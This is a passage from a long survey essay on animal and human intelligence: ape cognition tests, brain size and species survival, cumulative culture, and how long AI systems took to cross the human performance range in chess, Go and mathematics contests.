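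Other comparisons put the limit a little higher. *The Evolution of Intelligence* endorses the psychologist David Premack's rule of thumb that great apes can ordinarily reach the level of a child of three and a half, but no further. In one test behind such estimates, a chimpanzee or child chooses between two piles of sweets and receives the other pile. Chimpanzees who see real sweets keep reaching for the larger pile and getting the smaller. Those who have learned number symbols can solve the problem when numerals replace the sweets, as children can from about three and a half. Humans taught the chimpanzees these symbols, so their success shows how much a taught skill can add without any increase in intelligence.

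If apes can do no more than a child of three and a half, as Premack's rule holds, the gap between apes and humans is roughly the gap between that child and an adult, which is more than a slight difference in intelligence. Some of that gap comes from schooling and experience. But the capacity to benefit from schooling is part of intelligence, and apes seem to fall furthest behind in it.

Herrmann's tests also cast doubt on the idea that species with bigger brains score higher on everything. In 2020, Claudia Fichtel and colleagues gave the same tasks to three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, whose brain weighs about two grams, compared with about 400 for an ape's. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones, and the three lemur species did not differ significantly from one another. But the social tasks, which make up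 half the set, may be poor at separating species, since the apes' scores on them were already low.

Evan MacLean and colleagues found a clearer link with brain size in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), a study of 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In another, it watched food move from a familiar hiding place to a new one and had to resist searching the old one. A species' absolute brain size predicted its scores better than its brain size relative to its body. Two years later, however, Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens, whose brains weigh roughly 15 grams, got the tube task right every time, matching the best apes. Birds' neurons are densely packed, so neuron count fits this result better than brain size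 does.

One well-trained chimpanzee can match well-trained humans on a test of short-term memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu could glance at five numerals scattered over a screen, watch them turn into white squares, and touch the squares in numerical order. With only 210 milliseconds to look, he succeeded about 80 percent of the time, while university students managed about 40 percent. But Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise, they reached Ayumu's level. The results therefore don't show that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans, as many people had concluded.

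Researchers have more recently tested chimpanzees' reasoning. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues let chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary choose between two boxes, one of which held food. The animals saw or heard a clue that favoured one box, made a choice, and then got a clue that favoured the other. They tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to stay when it was weaker. They also discounted a clue after learning that something other than food could have produced it. Philosophers have often treated this kind of weighing as a mark of human reason. The chimpanzees used it to find food within a minute or so, which is much simpler than revising a scientific theory, but the researchers designed the experiments to make simple habits an unlikely explanation.

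### Whether one test can be fair to several species

The children in Herrmann's study took instructions from an adult of their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes faced a human and had to copy people and follow their gaze. The primatologist Frans de Waal complained that such comparisons handicap the apes. Dogs, by contrast, have lived with people for thousands of years, and they often follow a pointing finger better than chimpanzees do. They would rank above chimpanzees on a test of gestures, though far below them on a test of tool use.

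An animal can also fail a test because of its body. Gibbons did badly for years on problems that required pulling a string to get food. In the 1960s, Benjamin Beck pointed out that their long, hooked hands cannot easily pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, they solved the problems. Snakes are even harder to test. They feed rarely, so food is a weak reward, and they rely on smell more than most laboratory tasks allow. Young corn snakes that looked poor at mazes built for rats learned which of several holes led to shelter. Most people rank snakes low, perhaps partly because researchers have designed so few experiments for them.

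Upbringing also affects scores. *The Evolution of Intelligence* stresses that an ape's abilities depend heavily on how it grew up and what it has learned, and that researchers comparing apes with humans have not always taken enough care over this. An ape with a poor upbringing may score below what its species can do. The survey also describes the opposite complaint, that people artificially boost the apes they raise, so the animals' best performances shouldn't count. Both complaints are reasonable, but the first implies that the measured gap is too wide and the second that it is too narrow. The gap is wider when tests measure what apes typically do than when they measure what the most gifted and best-taught ape can do.

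Testers can correct for some of this by varying the reward, the materials and the teacher until an animal does its best. They still cannot find a neutral set of tasks, since a test full of hiding places would favour Kelly's squirrel. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, rejects calling primates uniformly more intelligent than other mammals. That is sound advice about a total score, but it leaves open whether humans lead on the particular abilities that matter for science and technology, where no other species competes.

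### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". Much of the evidence since then supports him. Until the 1960s many scholars thought that only humans made tools, but then Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees make them. *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that great apes have invented gestures, solved problems together, learned simple sign language and shown some grasp of what others know. Herculano-Houzel likewise thinks that humans probably differ from other animals in the combination and extent of their abilities, rather than in having any that are truly unique.

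In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that no one had shown a difference in intelligence, in kind or amount, among vertebrates other than humans. A goldfish may fail at something a monkey can do because of its eyesight, its movements or its interest in the reward, and Macphail thought researchers had never ruled out all of these. He set humans apart because they have language. If he was right, snakes, dogs and chimpanzees do not differ in intelligence, and the only gap is between them and humans.

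His hypothesis is useful because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who ranks animals, but it is hard to refute because a defender can always find another reason why an animal did badly. The evidence against it has grown. Great apes consistently reach higher levels than monkeys, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence*. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2007 analysis of many studies in which absolute brain size was the best predictor of mental ability among non-human primates. Differences that appear across many unrelated tasks are hard to explain by eyesight or hunger every time.

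Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human minds differ in kind from those of all other animals. They accept that other animals perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but think only humans reinterpret these as abstract relations, in which very different things can play the same role. A child, for example, can see that bark is to a tree as skin is to a person, though bark and skin look different.

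In one key test, an animal sees two identical objects, such as two shoes, and must pick another identical pair, such as two cups, over a cup and a spoon. Some chimpanzees with symbol training succeed, and *The Evolution of Intelligence* counts this as simple analogical reasoning. Penn and his colleagues reply that the animal may only be comparing how much variety it sees in each display. They cite pigeons and baboons that sort large arrays of pictures into "same" and "different" but do much worse when each array has only a few pictures. The objection to this test is fair, but a critic who demands proof of abstraction could raise a similar one to almost any result from an animal that cannot talk.

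Darwin and his critics could both be partly right, since gradual changes in a brain can carry it over a threshold. If human minds differ from those of other animals only in degree, researchers might still hope to extend the trend from chimpanzees through humans to machines. But the trend among other animals can't predict the abilities of humans or machines if the difference is one of kind.

Apes raised among people offer the best evidence on whether upbringing alone explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. She was ahead of him on many early tasks but never learned to speak. Because the chimpanzee voice is limited, later researchers taught apes sign language. The apes learned many signs and invented a few, but none could converse as well as an ordinary four-year-old.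 These apes had a human home, teachers and culture to learn from, so differences in the brain must account for much of the remaining gap.

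## Whether more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones

Something other than the differences between ape and human brains may have given humans control over other animals. If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, other intelligent animals would control less intelligent ones, and humans would be an extreme case of a common pattern. If no other species does this, humans are the only example on which to base forecasts about machines.

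### Chimpanzees, leopards and snakes

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers what we might see if more intelligent species dominated less intelligent ones. Smarter animals might face no threat from less intelligent ones, or might wipe out those that threaten them, or the smartest animal in each region might control the local ecosystem. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no evidence for any of these.

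Chimpanzees make a good test because they live alongside predators that most people would consider less intelligent. McLester and colleagues (2016) list these predators as lions, leopards, spotted hyenas and African wild dogs. In some populations, leopards may have caused almost 40 percent of adult chimpanzee deaths, according to research by Christophe Boesch cited in *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter*. The danger varies widely by place. Kyoto University's *Causes of mortality in M group chimpanzees during 19 years (1980-1999)* lists 207 deaths at Mahale in Tanzania. Predators caused at least six of them, all in 1989, disease caused 56, and 91 had no known cause.

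Chimpanzees also kill other animals. A group at Mahale once surrounded a leopard's den and killed a cub, and researchers at Ngogo in Uganda blamed chimpanzee hunting for a steep fall in the number of red colobus monkeys. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* describes two fatal group attacks in Gabon. The colobus case comes closest to dominance because hunting appears to have reduced the local population, but chimpanzees do not manage the monkeys or keep leopards out of the forest.

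Ranking the species by population gives yet another order. Chimpanzees are endangered, with at most about 300,000 left in the wild, whereas dogs number in the hundreds of millions. Wolves have larger brains than dogs of the same size but number only a few hundred thousand. Dogs are numerous because people feed and breed them, so their numbers reflect human dominance more than their own abilities.

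Deaths are also a poor measure of dominance. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebite kills between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year, yet snakes do not control how people live. Snakebite kills tens of thousands of people a year in India but only about two in Australia, which also has many highly venomous snakes. Australians are no more intelligent than Indians, but they are less likely to be bitten while farming by hand and more likely to reach a hospital with antivenom in time.

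A commenter on the chimpanzee post uses the Hawk-Dove game, a model of animal conflict, to explain why the cleverer side need not win. Two animals want something worth *V*. Hawks fight for it and doves back down, and the loser of a fight pays a cost *C*. If *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles at a share of hawks equal to

*V* / *C*.

With a prize worth 2 and an injury worth -10, only a fifth of the animals are hawks. A venomous snake can make a fight so dangerous that a much cleverer animal does best to leave it alone. Humans escaped this limit partly by inventing weapons that work from a distance, and another commenter suggests that this was when intelligence became an advantage.

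### Large brains and survival

Intelligence may still help animals survive, even if it does not let them dominate other species. People have unintentionally tested this by releasing animals in places where their species had never lived. Sol, Bacher and colleagues studied more than 400 such releases in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008). About three quarters led to lasting populations. Mammals with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released. Absolute brain size made no difference, although it predicted performance better than relative brain size did in MacLean's tests of self-control.

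In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern in more than 600 releases of birds. They attribute the advantage to innovation, since birds with larger brains tried new behaviour more readily. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) extended the finding to reptiles and amphibians in six of the seven regions they studied, but in the seventh, Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. They also warn that a larger brain may help by sharpening an animal's senses or improving its movement, without making it more intelligent.

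Other studies found no advantage for larger brains. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that brain size did not predict which parrots settled in the United States, but how long ago they had arrived did. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that parental care and fertility mattered more than brain size among 39 introduced fish species. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that bird families with larger brains were no more likely to reach remote islands. Island birds do have larger brains, but mostly because they evolved them after they arrived.

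Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a successful strategy over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. But this compares a whole group of animals with a single species. No living species of horseshoe crab is nearly that old, and our ancestors were already vertebrates 450 million years ago. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so it is too early to judge ours. Klotz acknowledges that the human record is short and that we notice ancient lineages only because they survived.

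Klotz also argues that intelligence did not help animals through mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small animals with varied diets and those that burrowed or lived in water were the most likely to survive. Klotz notes that palaeontologists have not identified intelligence as a survival factor. But researchers cannot find an effect they did not test for, and no animal alive at the time had anything like human intelligence.

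Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, tested whether smaller-brained mammals were more likely to die out in the wave of extinctions that began about 115,000 years ago. They compared 50 extinct mammal species with 291 living ones. For a given body size, the survivors' brains were 53 percent larger on average after allowing for differences between the main groups of mammals, and 14 percent larger after a closer correction for shared ancestry. Body size still mattered more than brain size for whether a species survived.

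Klotz's best evidence that large brains are a burden comes from Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. Among 474 living species, those with larger brains for their size tended to have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, all of which make it harder to recover from losses. In most groups, brain size had no direct effect on vulnerability. But most of the threats these animals face now come from humans. Eric Abelson found that over the past 40 million years a larger brain made extinction less likely for most carnivores, and he thinks humans have since reversed this (UT Austin, *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*). An intelligent species that breeds slowly may therefore do well until a more capable species takes its land.

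Klotz adds that only general intelligence lets a species threaten its own existence, for example with nuclear weapons. Animals without it can still cause their own local population to collapse. People released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea in 1944. By 1963 there were about 6,000, which had eaten most of the lichen, and three years later only 42 were left. But reindeer could not endanger their whole species this way. Humans' ability to destroy themselves is a reason to doubt that they will last, but it is also a sign of how capable they have become.

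Klotz suggests total weight as another measure of success, and by that measure bacteria far outdo humans. The study he cites, by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, also estimated that people and their livestock together weigh more than twenty times as much as all wild mammals. This second comparison is better evidence of dominance, because people decide how many cattle there are and how much land is left for wild animals.

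### Modern brains before modern power

Our own species has had large brains for much longer than it has had great power.

| Event | Years ago (approximate) | Share of our species' history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens*, with brains of modern size | 300,000 | 0% |
| People reach Australia | at least 50,000 | 83% |
| Farming begins | 12,000 | 96% |
| Writing begins | 5,000 | 98% |
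| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 99.9% |

Human brains may have changed in ways other than size. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that early human brains were as large as ours but less rounded, and that they reached their present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This change in shape could reflect a change in how people thought, but it was complete more than 20,000 years before farming began.

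Farming then began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. Brains are unlikely to have improved separately in each place over that period. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger have argued that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and unstable for farming, and that it became practical once conditions settled. If so, people were intelligent enough to farm long before the climate allowed it.

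The disappearance of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago is the nearest thing we have to a contest between two species of similar intelligence. Their brains were at least as large as ours, and neither species farmed at the time. Modern humans replaced them, although the two also interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans may have been slightly more intelligent, or they may have had larger populations and more contact between groups, but we can't tell which from the bones and tools.

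Humans already had considerable power before farming, so Chapman's claim that they were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years goes too far. They crossed the sea to reach Australia and lived everywhere from deserts to the Arctic, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. *How Humans and Apes Are Different, and Why It Matters* traces the human way of life through two million years of changes in bodies and behaviour. *Mortality rates among wild chimpanzees* (2001), which combines records from five sites, puts chimpanzees' life expectancy at birth below 15 years and finds that modern hunter-gatherers survive markedly better.

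The loss of large animals may be the clearest early sign of human dominance. Dembitzer and colleagues note that extinctions were most severe in the Americas and Oceania, where animals had never met people before. The group that includes sloths and anteaters once had members weighing 4.6 tonnes, but its largest living member in their data is an anteater of about 24 kilograms. The climate was also changing quickly during part of this period, and researchers still disagree about how many of the extinctions hunters caused. If hunting was the main cause, small bands of foragers with stone-tipped weapons wiped out many of the large animals on whole continents.

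Klotz estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, about as many as there are chimpanzees today. An observer at the time would have had little reason to expect the human population to reach eight billion.

### Knowledge nobody could work out alone

Humans developed farming, writing and industry without any known increase in intelligence, so something else must have grown. Henrich proposes that it was accumulated knowledge, and supports this with stories of explorers who had modern brains but lacked local skills. Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in Arctic ice near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men who stayed with the expedition died, though Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and survived with nearly all of his small crew.

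In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills starved while eating nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King lived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. These stories are not controlled experiments, since Franklin had far more men to feed than Amundsen did, and disease weakened his crew. But the stories show that intelligent adults may fail to reinvent in months what a society has learned over centuries, even when their lives are at stake.

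Societies may also lose what they know. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its several thousand inhabitants had fewer kinds of tool than mainland Aboriginal people, and they had stopped making bone tools and eating scaly fish. In 2004 Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and most people fall short. If a typical learner falls short by α, the results vary by β, and there are *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

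−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The more people learn a skill, the better the chance that one of them will equal or surpass the expert. If α is nine times β, about 4,550 people must be learning the skill to keep it from declining, but if α is seven times β, about 620 are enough. A fall in population can therefore turn steady improvement into steady loss, even if nobody becomes less intelligent.

Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that environment explains the size of foragers' toolkits better than population does, and that Tasmanian tools were adequate for local needs. Tasmanians also kept using bone tools for thousands of years after the island was cut off. They may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish were better food. Much of the written evidence comes from colonists who were destroying the society they described.

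In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in ten Pacific island societies by counting the kinds of tool each used to get food from the sea. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones. Going by those two extremes, doubling the population brings about 24 percent more kinds of tool. The sample was small, and there were exceptions. Yap, for example, had more than twice as many kinds of tool as the Trobriand Islands, with fewer people. Other researchers compared hunter-gatherers in many climates and found that the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population did.

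An experiment can separate group size from climate. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Players could then copy one another and try improvements. Larger groups preserved the net better and improved the arrowhead more. But when Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people make paper aeroplanes, seeing more examples did not help. Having more people to learn from probably matters most when a skill is hard to work out from the finished object.

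For years, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented for themselves. Two experiments published in 2024 challenged this. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts. To open it, they had to fetch a ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball inside and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to open the box.

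Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open. The bees had to move one tab out of the way, without a reward, before they could push another to reach sugar. No bee worked this out alone, even after up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily rewarding the first step, and five of the 15 bees that watched the trained bees learned the whole sequence.

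So even an insect can learn something it seems unable to discover. But in both experiments humans made the discovery, and the animals did not improve on it. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman suggest that animal cultures can accumulate a little and then stop, whereas human culture keeps accumulating with no obvious end. That fits both experiments, though it does not explain why human culture does not stop.

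Because genes and culture have evolved together for so long, comparing humans with apes today may not reveal what started the process. Humans have small guts suited to cooked food, for example, but that does not mean small guts led to the discovery of fire. Similarly, children's talent for imitation could be a cause of cultural life, a result of it, or both.

### A gradient or a threshold

Animals with larger brains often survive slightly better in new places, but no species except ours controls others on any large scale. If dominance rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees would control their neighbours a little, and monkeys somewhat less. The evidence suggests that each increase in intelligence helps survival a little, but that dominance requires passing a threshold.

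The threshold seems to have been a point at which groups gained knowledge faster than they lost it, not necessarily a level of individual intelligence. Crossing it took at least tens of thousands of years.

A small improvement in the brain's ability to learn could still have made later generations far more capable. In Henrich's model, suppose 2,000 people practise a skill for which α is nine times β. They slowly lose the skill, because keeping it takes about 4,550 people. If they learn slightly better, so that α is eight times β, keeping it takes about 1,670, and the same 2,000 people improve the skill in every generation. The same improvement would make little difference to 100 people, who would still lose the skill, or to 100,000, who were already improving it.

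We know of only one species that has crossed this threshold, but that does not prove that crossing it is rare. The first species to cross may prevent others from following, as modern humans perhaps did with Neanderthals. With only one case, we also cannot tell how much intelligence a species needs before large groups and accumulated knowledge begin to help it, or whether there is a similar threshold above human intelligence.

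## What differences in intelligence do among humans

Species differ in hands, speech, diet and inherited knowledge as well as intelligence. Comparing people comes closest to isolating intelligence, because they share the same basic brain structure and, for the most part, the same stock of knowledge. If small gains in intelligence bring large gains in capability, slightly smarter people should get far more done than everyone else. The width of the range of human intelligence also matters for forecasts, because machines should take longer to cross a wide range than a narrow one.

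### The ladder from mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the Read the Sequences website, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence that places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two are almost together, and the line continues to the right. Most people picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky calls the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

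In a talk quoted in Haas (2015), *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom uses the same ladder to forecast AI progress. He expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. He then expects it to continue beyond human level, passing the physicist Ed Witten only moments later.

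The distances in the drawing could represent either how well a mind performs or how hard it is to build, which AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* treats as separate measures. Similar brains can be far apart on either one. A brain-dead person has much the same brain structure as a living person, but nobody would infer that an AI at the brain-dead person's level is nearly at the living person's level.

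### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts tested the forecast by looking up when machines reached various human levels at particular tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
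| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | about 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts puts the end date at 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross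 the human range in English draughts* (2020).

Even with generous allowances for error, programs took decades to cross the human range in board games, longer than the ladder predicts. Board games can't test the lower rungs, though, because other animals don't play them. The first complete chess program already played like a human beginner, so chess programs were never below the human range.

How long AI took to cross the range of human ability in Go depends on the starting point. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts more than 30 years from beginner to champion. The last stretch, from strong amateur to champion, was faster. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* points out that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, but AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol six months later.

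The crossing was shortest for labelling photographs, partly because almost nobody practises it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on the median of five people who tried the task, which was 81 percent correct, and its trained level on the better of two annotators, who was right 94.9 percent of the time. If millions of children grew up competing at this, the champion would probably make fewer mistakes and the crossing would have taken longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers only the top of the range, yet machines still needed ten years to cross it. For StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years to reach a high professional level, which is not quite the top.

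Mathematics contests suggest a faster pace for recent systems. When OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems and its successor o1 74 percent. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, though they worked on one problem for up to three days. In July 2025, 14 months after the release of GPT-4o, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit. Five students scored a perfect 42 that year, so the best humans were still ahead.

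Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI crossed it in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years. That is closer to his drawing than to the decades in the table. He had also won a bet with Christiano that an AI would earn an olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. Still, five years is long enough for people to use and study many systems inside the human range, which they could not do in the few moments Bostrom described in his talk.

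### Why the crossings took so long

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2017 essay on Einstein and the mouse, found Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's measurements equally hard to dismiss, so he looked for ways to reconcile them. One of his ideas is that people play chess using mental processes poorly suited to it. The brain handles very hard mathematics when someone catches a ball, yet most people struggle with mental arithmetic. He compares this to a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. A chess beginner may be relying on a similarly slow workaround, while a master has learned to use the brain's fast pattern recognition. If so, people would differ enormously at tasks their brains did not evolve for, even if those brains were nearly alike.

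Machines' abilities are also uneven, so a program that is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others can average within the human range for years. Alexander accepts this but finds it odd that the average falls there so often.

One of his readers suggested the simpler explanation that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so nobody organises one at filling in spreadsheets. Electronic computers were far better than people at arithmetic almost from the start, but the table omits that crossing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports a related gap in the records, since researchers have tested some programs only against experts. A list of tasks that people found worth timing will therefore contain too many slow crossings.

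Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is vast. Suppose mice score 10 on a zoological IQ test, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved at a steady pace and took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. Alexander cautions against taking comfort from this, because if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

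AI Impacts offers some evidence that human intelligence varies widely. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These gaps may overstate differences in intelligence, because the Putnam's organisers choose problems that most entrants cannot solve, and a scientist's output also depends on training, colleagues and ambition.

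### Chess ratings and the room above the best player

Chess allows a closer look because thousands of players have ratings on a common scale. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Points scored for each point the weaker player scores |
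|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 700 | 98% | 56 |

A 100-point lead is hard to notice in a single game, but the player who has it wins most long matches. Each additional 400 points multiplies the figure in the last column by ten.

Vinding uses this scale to argue that the human range is wide and the room above it small, the reverse of Yudkowsky's ladder. The estimated ceiling is 3,600, only about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882. That estimate needs checking, because engines now have ratings close to or above it. By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had reached 3,558. Another group of testers, Computer Chess Rating Lists, has since rated versions of the engine Stockfish above 3,600. AI Impacts knows of "no particular upper bound".

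Chess engines also kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. On AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and about 47 points a year from then until 2020. If the 700 points above Carlsen were close to the limit of possible chess skill, progress there should have been harder. But these steady gains required enormous increases in computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins with a machine that reached 1,631 in 1984 on a 4 MHz processor. The engine that passed human level in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz, 300 times as fast.

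Draws make any ceiling on chess ratings hard to interpret. Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, as a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer showed for draughts in 2007. Suppose a perfect player wins a share *w* of its games against a certain engine and draws the rest. Its score is then (1 + *w*)/2. If *w* is 10 percent, the score is 55 percent and the rating lead is only 35 points. If *w* is 50 percent, the score is 75 percent and the lead is 191 points. A very strong engine can therefore be rated close to the ceiling because it avoids losing, even if a perfect player would understand each position far better. Testers often start engines from lopsided positions to reduce draws, which widens the rating gaps between the same engines.

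A rating also has meaning only within the group of players who produced it. Engines mostly play other engines, while Carlsen plays other humans. Adding 100 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. The gap between 2,882 and 3,558 therefore depends on how well someone matched the two lists, and the engine list changes whenever the testers buy faster machines.

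A much more skilled player can still lose to an opponent with a modest advantage in material. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in six games that Komodo started without a knight, although its rating was hundreds of points above his. Programmers have since trained engines to play with such handicaps, and these do much better against strong humans, especially in fast games. So engines could still get better at beating people after they had little left to gain against each other. AI Impacts makes the same point about draughts, where a program that already plays perfectly could still get better at tricking weaker opponents.

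Vinding is right that skill at chess varies hugely among humans. His evidence for a low ceiling is weaker, because it reflects rules that let a careful player draw with a better one, and other fields may have no equivalent of a draw. Chess also gives players clear and rapid feedback, which many occupations lack. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. In fields without good feedback, experienced people may be little better than novices. Sotala adds that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that humans are close to them.

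### One champion against thousands

In 1999, Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day for every move. Four young players recommended moves, team members argued about them on a public forum, and the team played the most popular choice. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

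Voting does not add weaker players' abilities together, which helps explain why 50,000 of them did not crush him. If only 1 percent of a team can see the best move, that move loses the vote unless they persuade enough of the others. The game supports Yudkowsky's view that extra minds are a poor substitute for a better one, at least for a task as hard to divide as choosing a chess move.

The World still played far better than its average member could have. One of its four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, proposed a new tenth move that gave Kasparov serious trouble, and she and others organised the forum's analysis. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a team of nearly 70,000 people in 2024, but in 2025 a team of more than 143,000 did better than the World had, drawing with Carlsen in a version of chess that shuffles the pieces at the start. Some members of these recent teams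 may have consulted engines, which would make the draw less impressive. Even so, a well-organised crowd can make up for at least some of a champion's advantage, and most important work is easier to divide than a chess game.

### Ability and achievement

Psychologists have followed large groups of people for decades to see whether high scorers on ability tests achieve more. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris examined four studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People who scored higher in youth tended to do better in education, work, health and social life. For most outcomes the relationship was roughly linear or almost absent, and the researchers found no level beyond which more ability stopped helping. Ability accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in any outcome, and for almost none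 in some.

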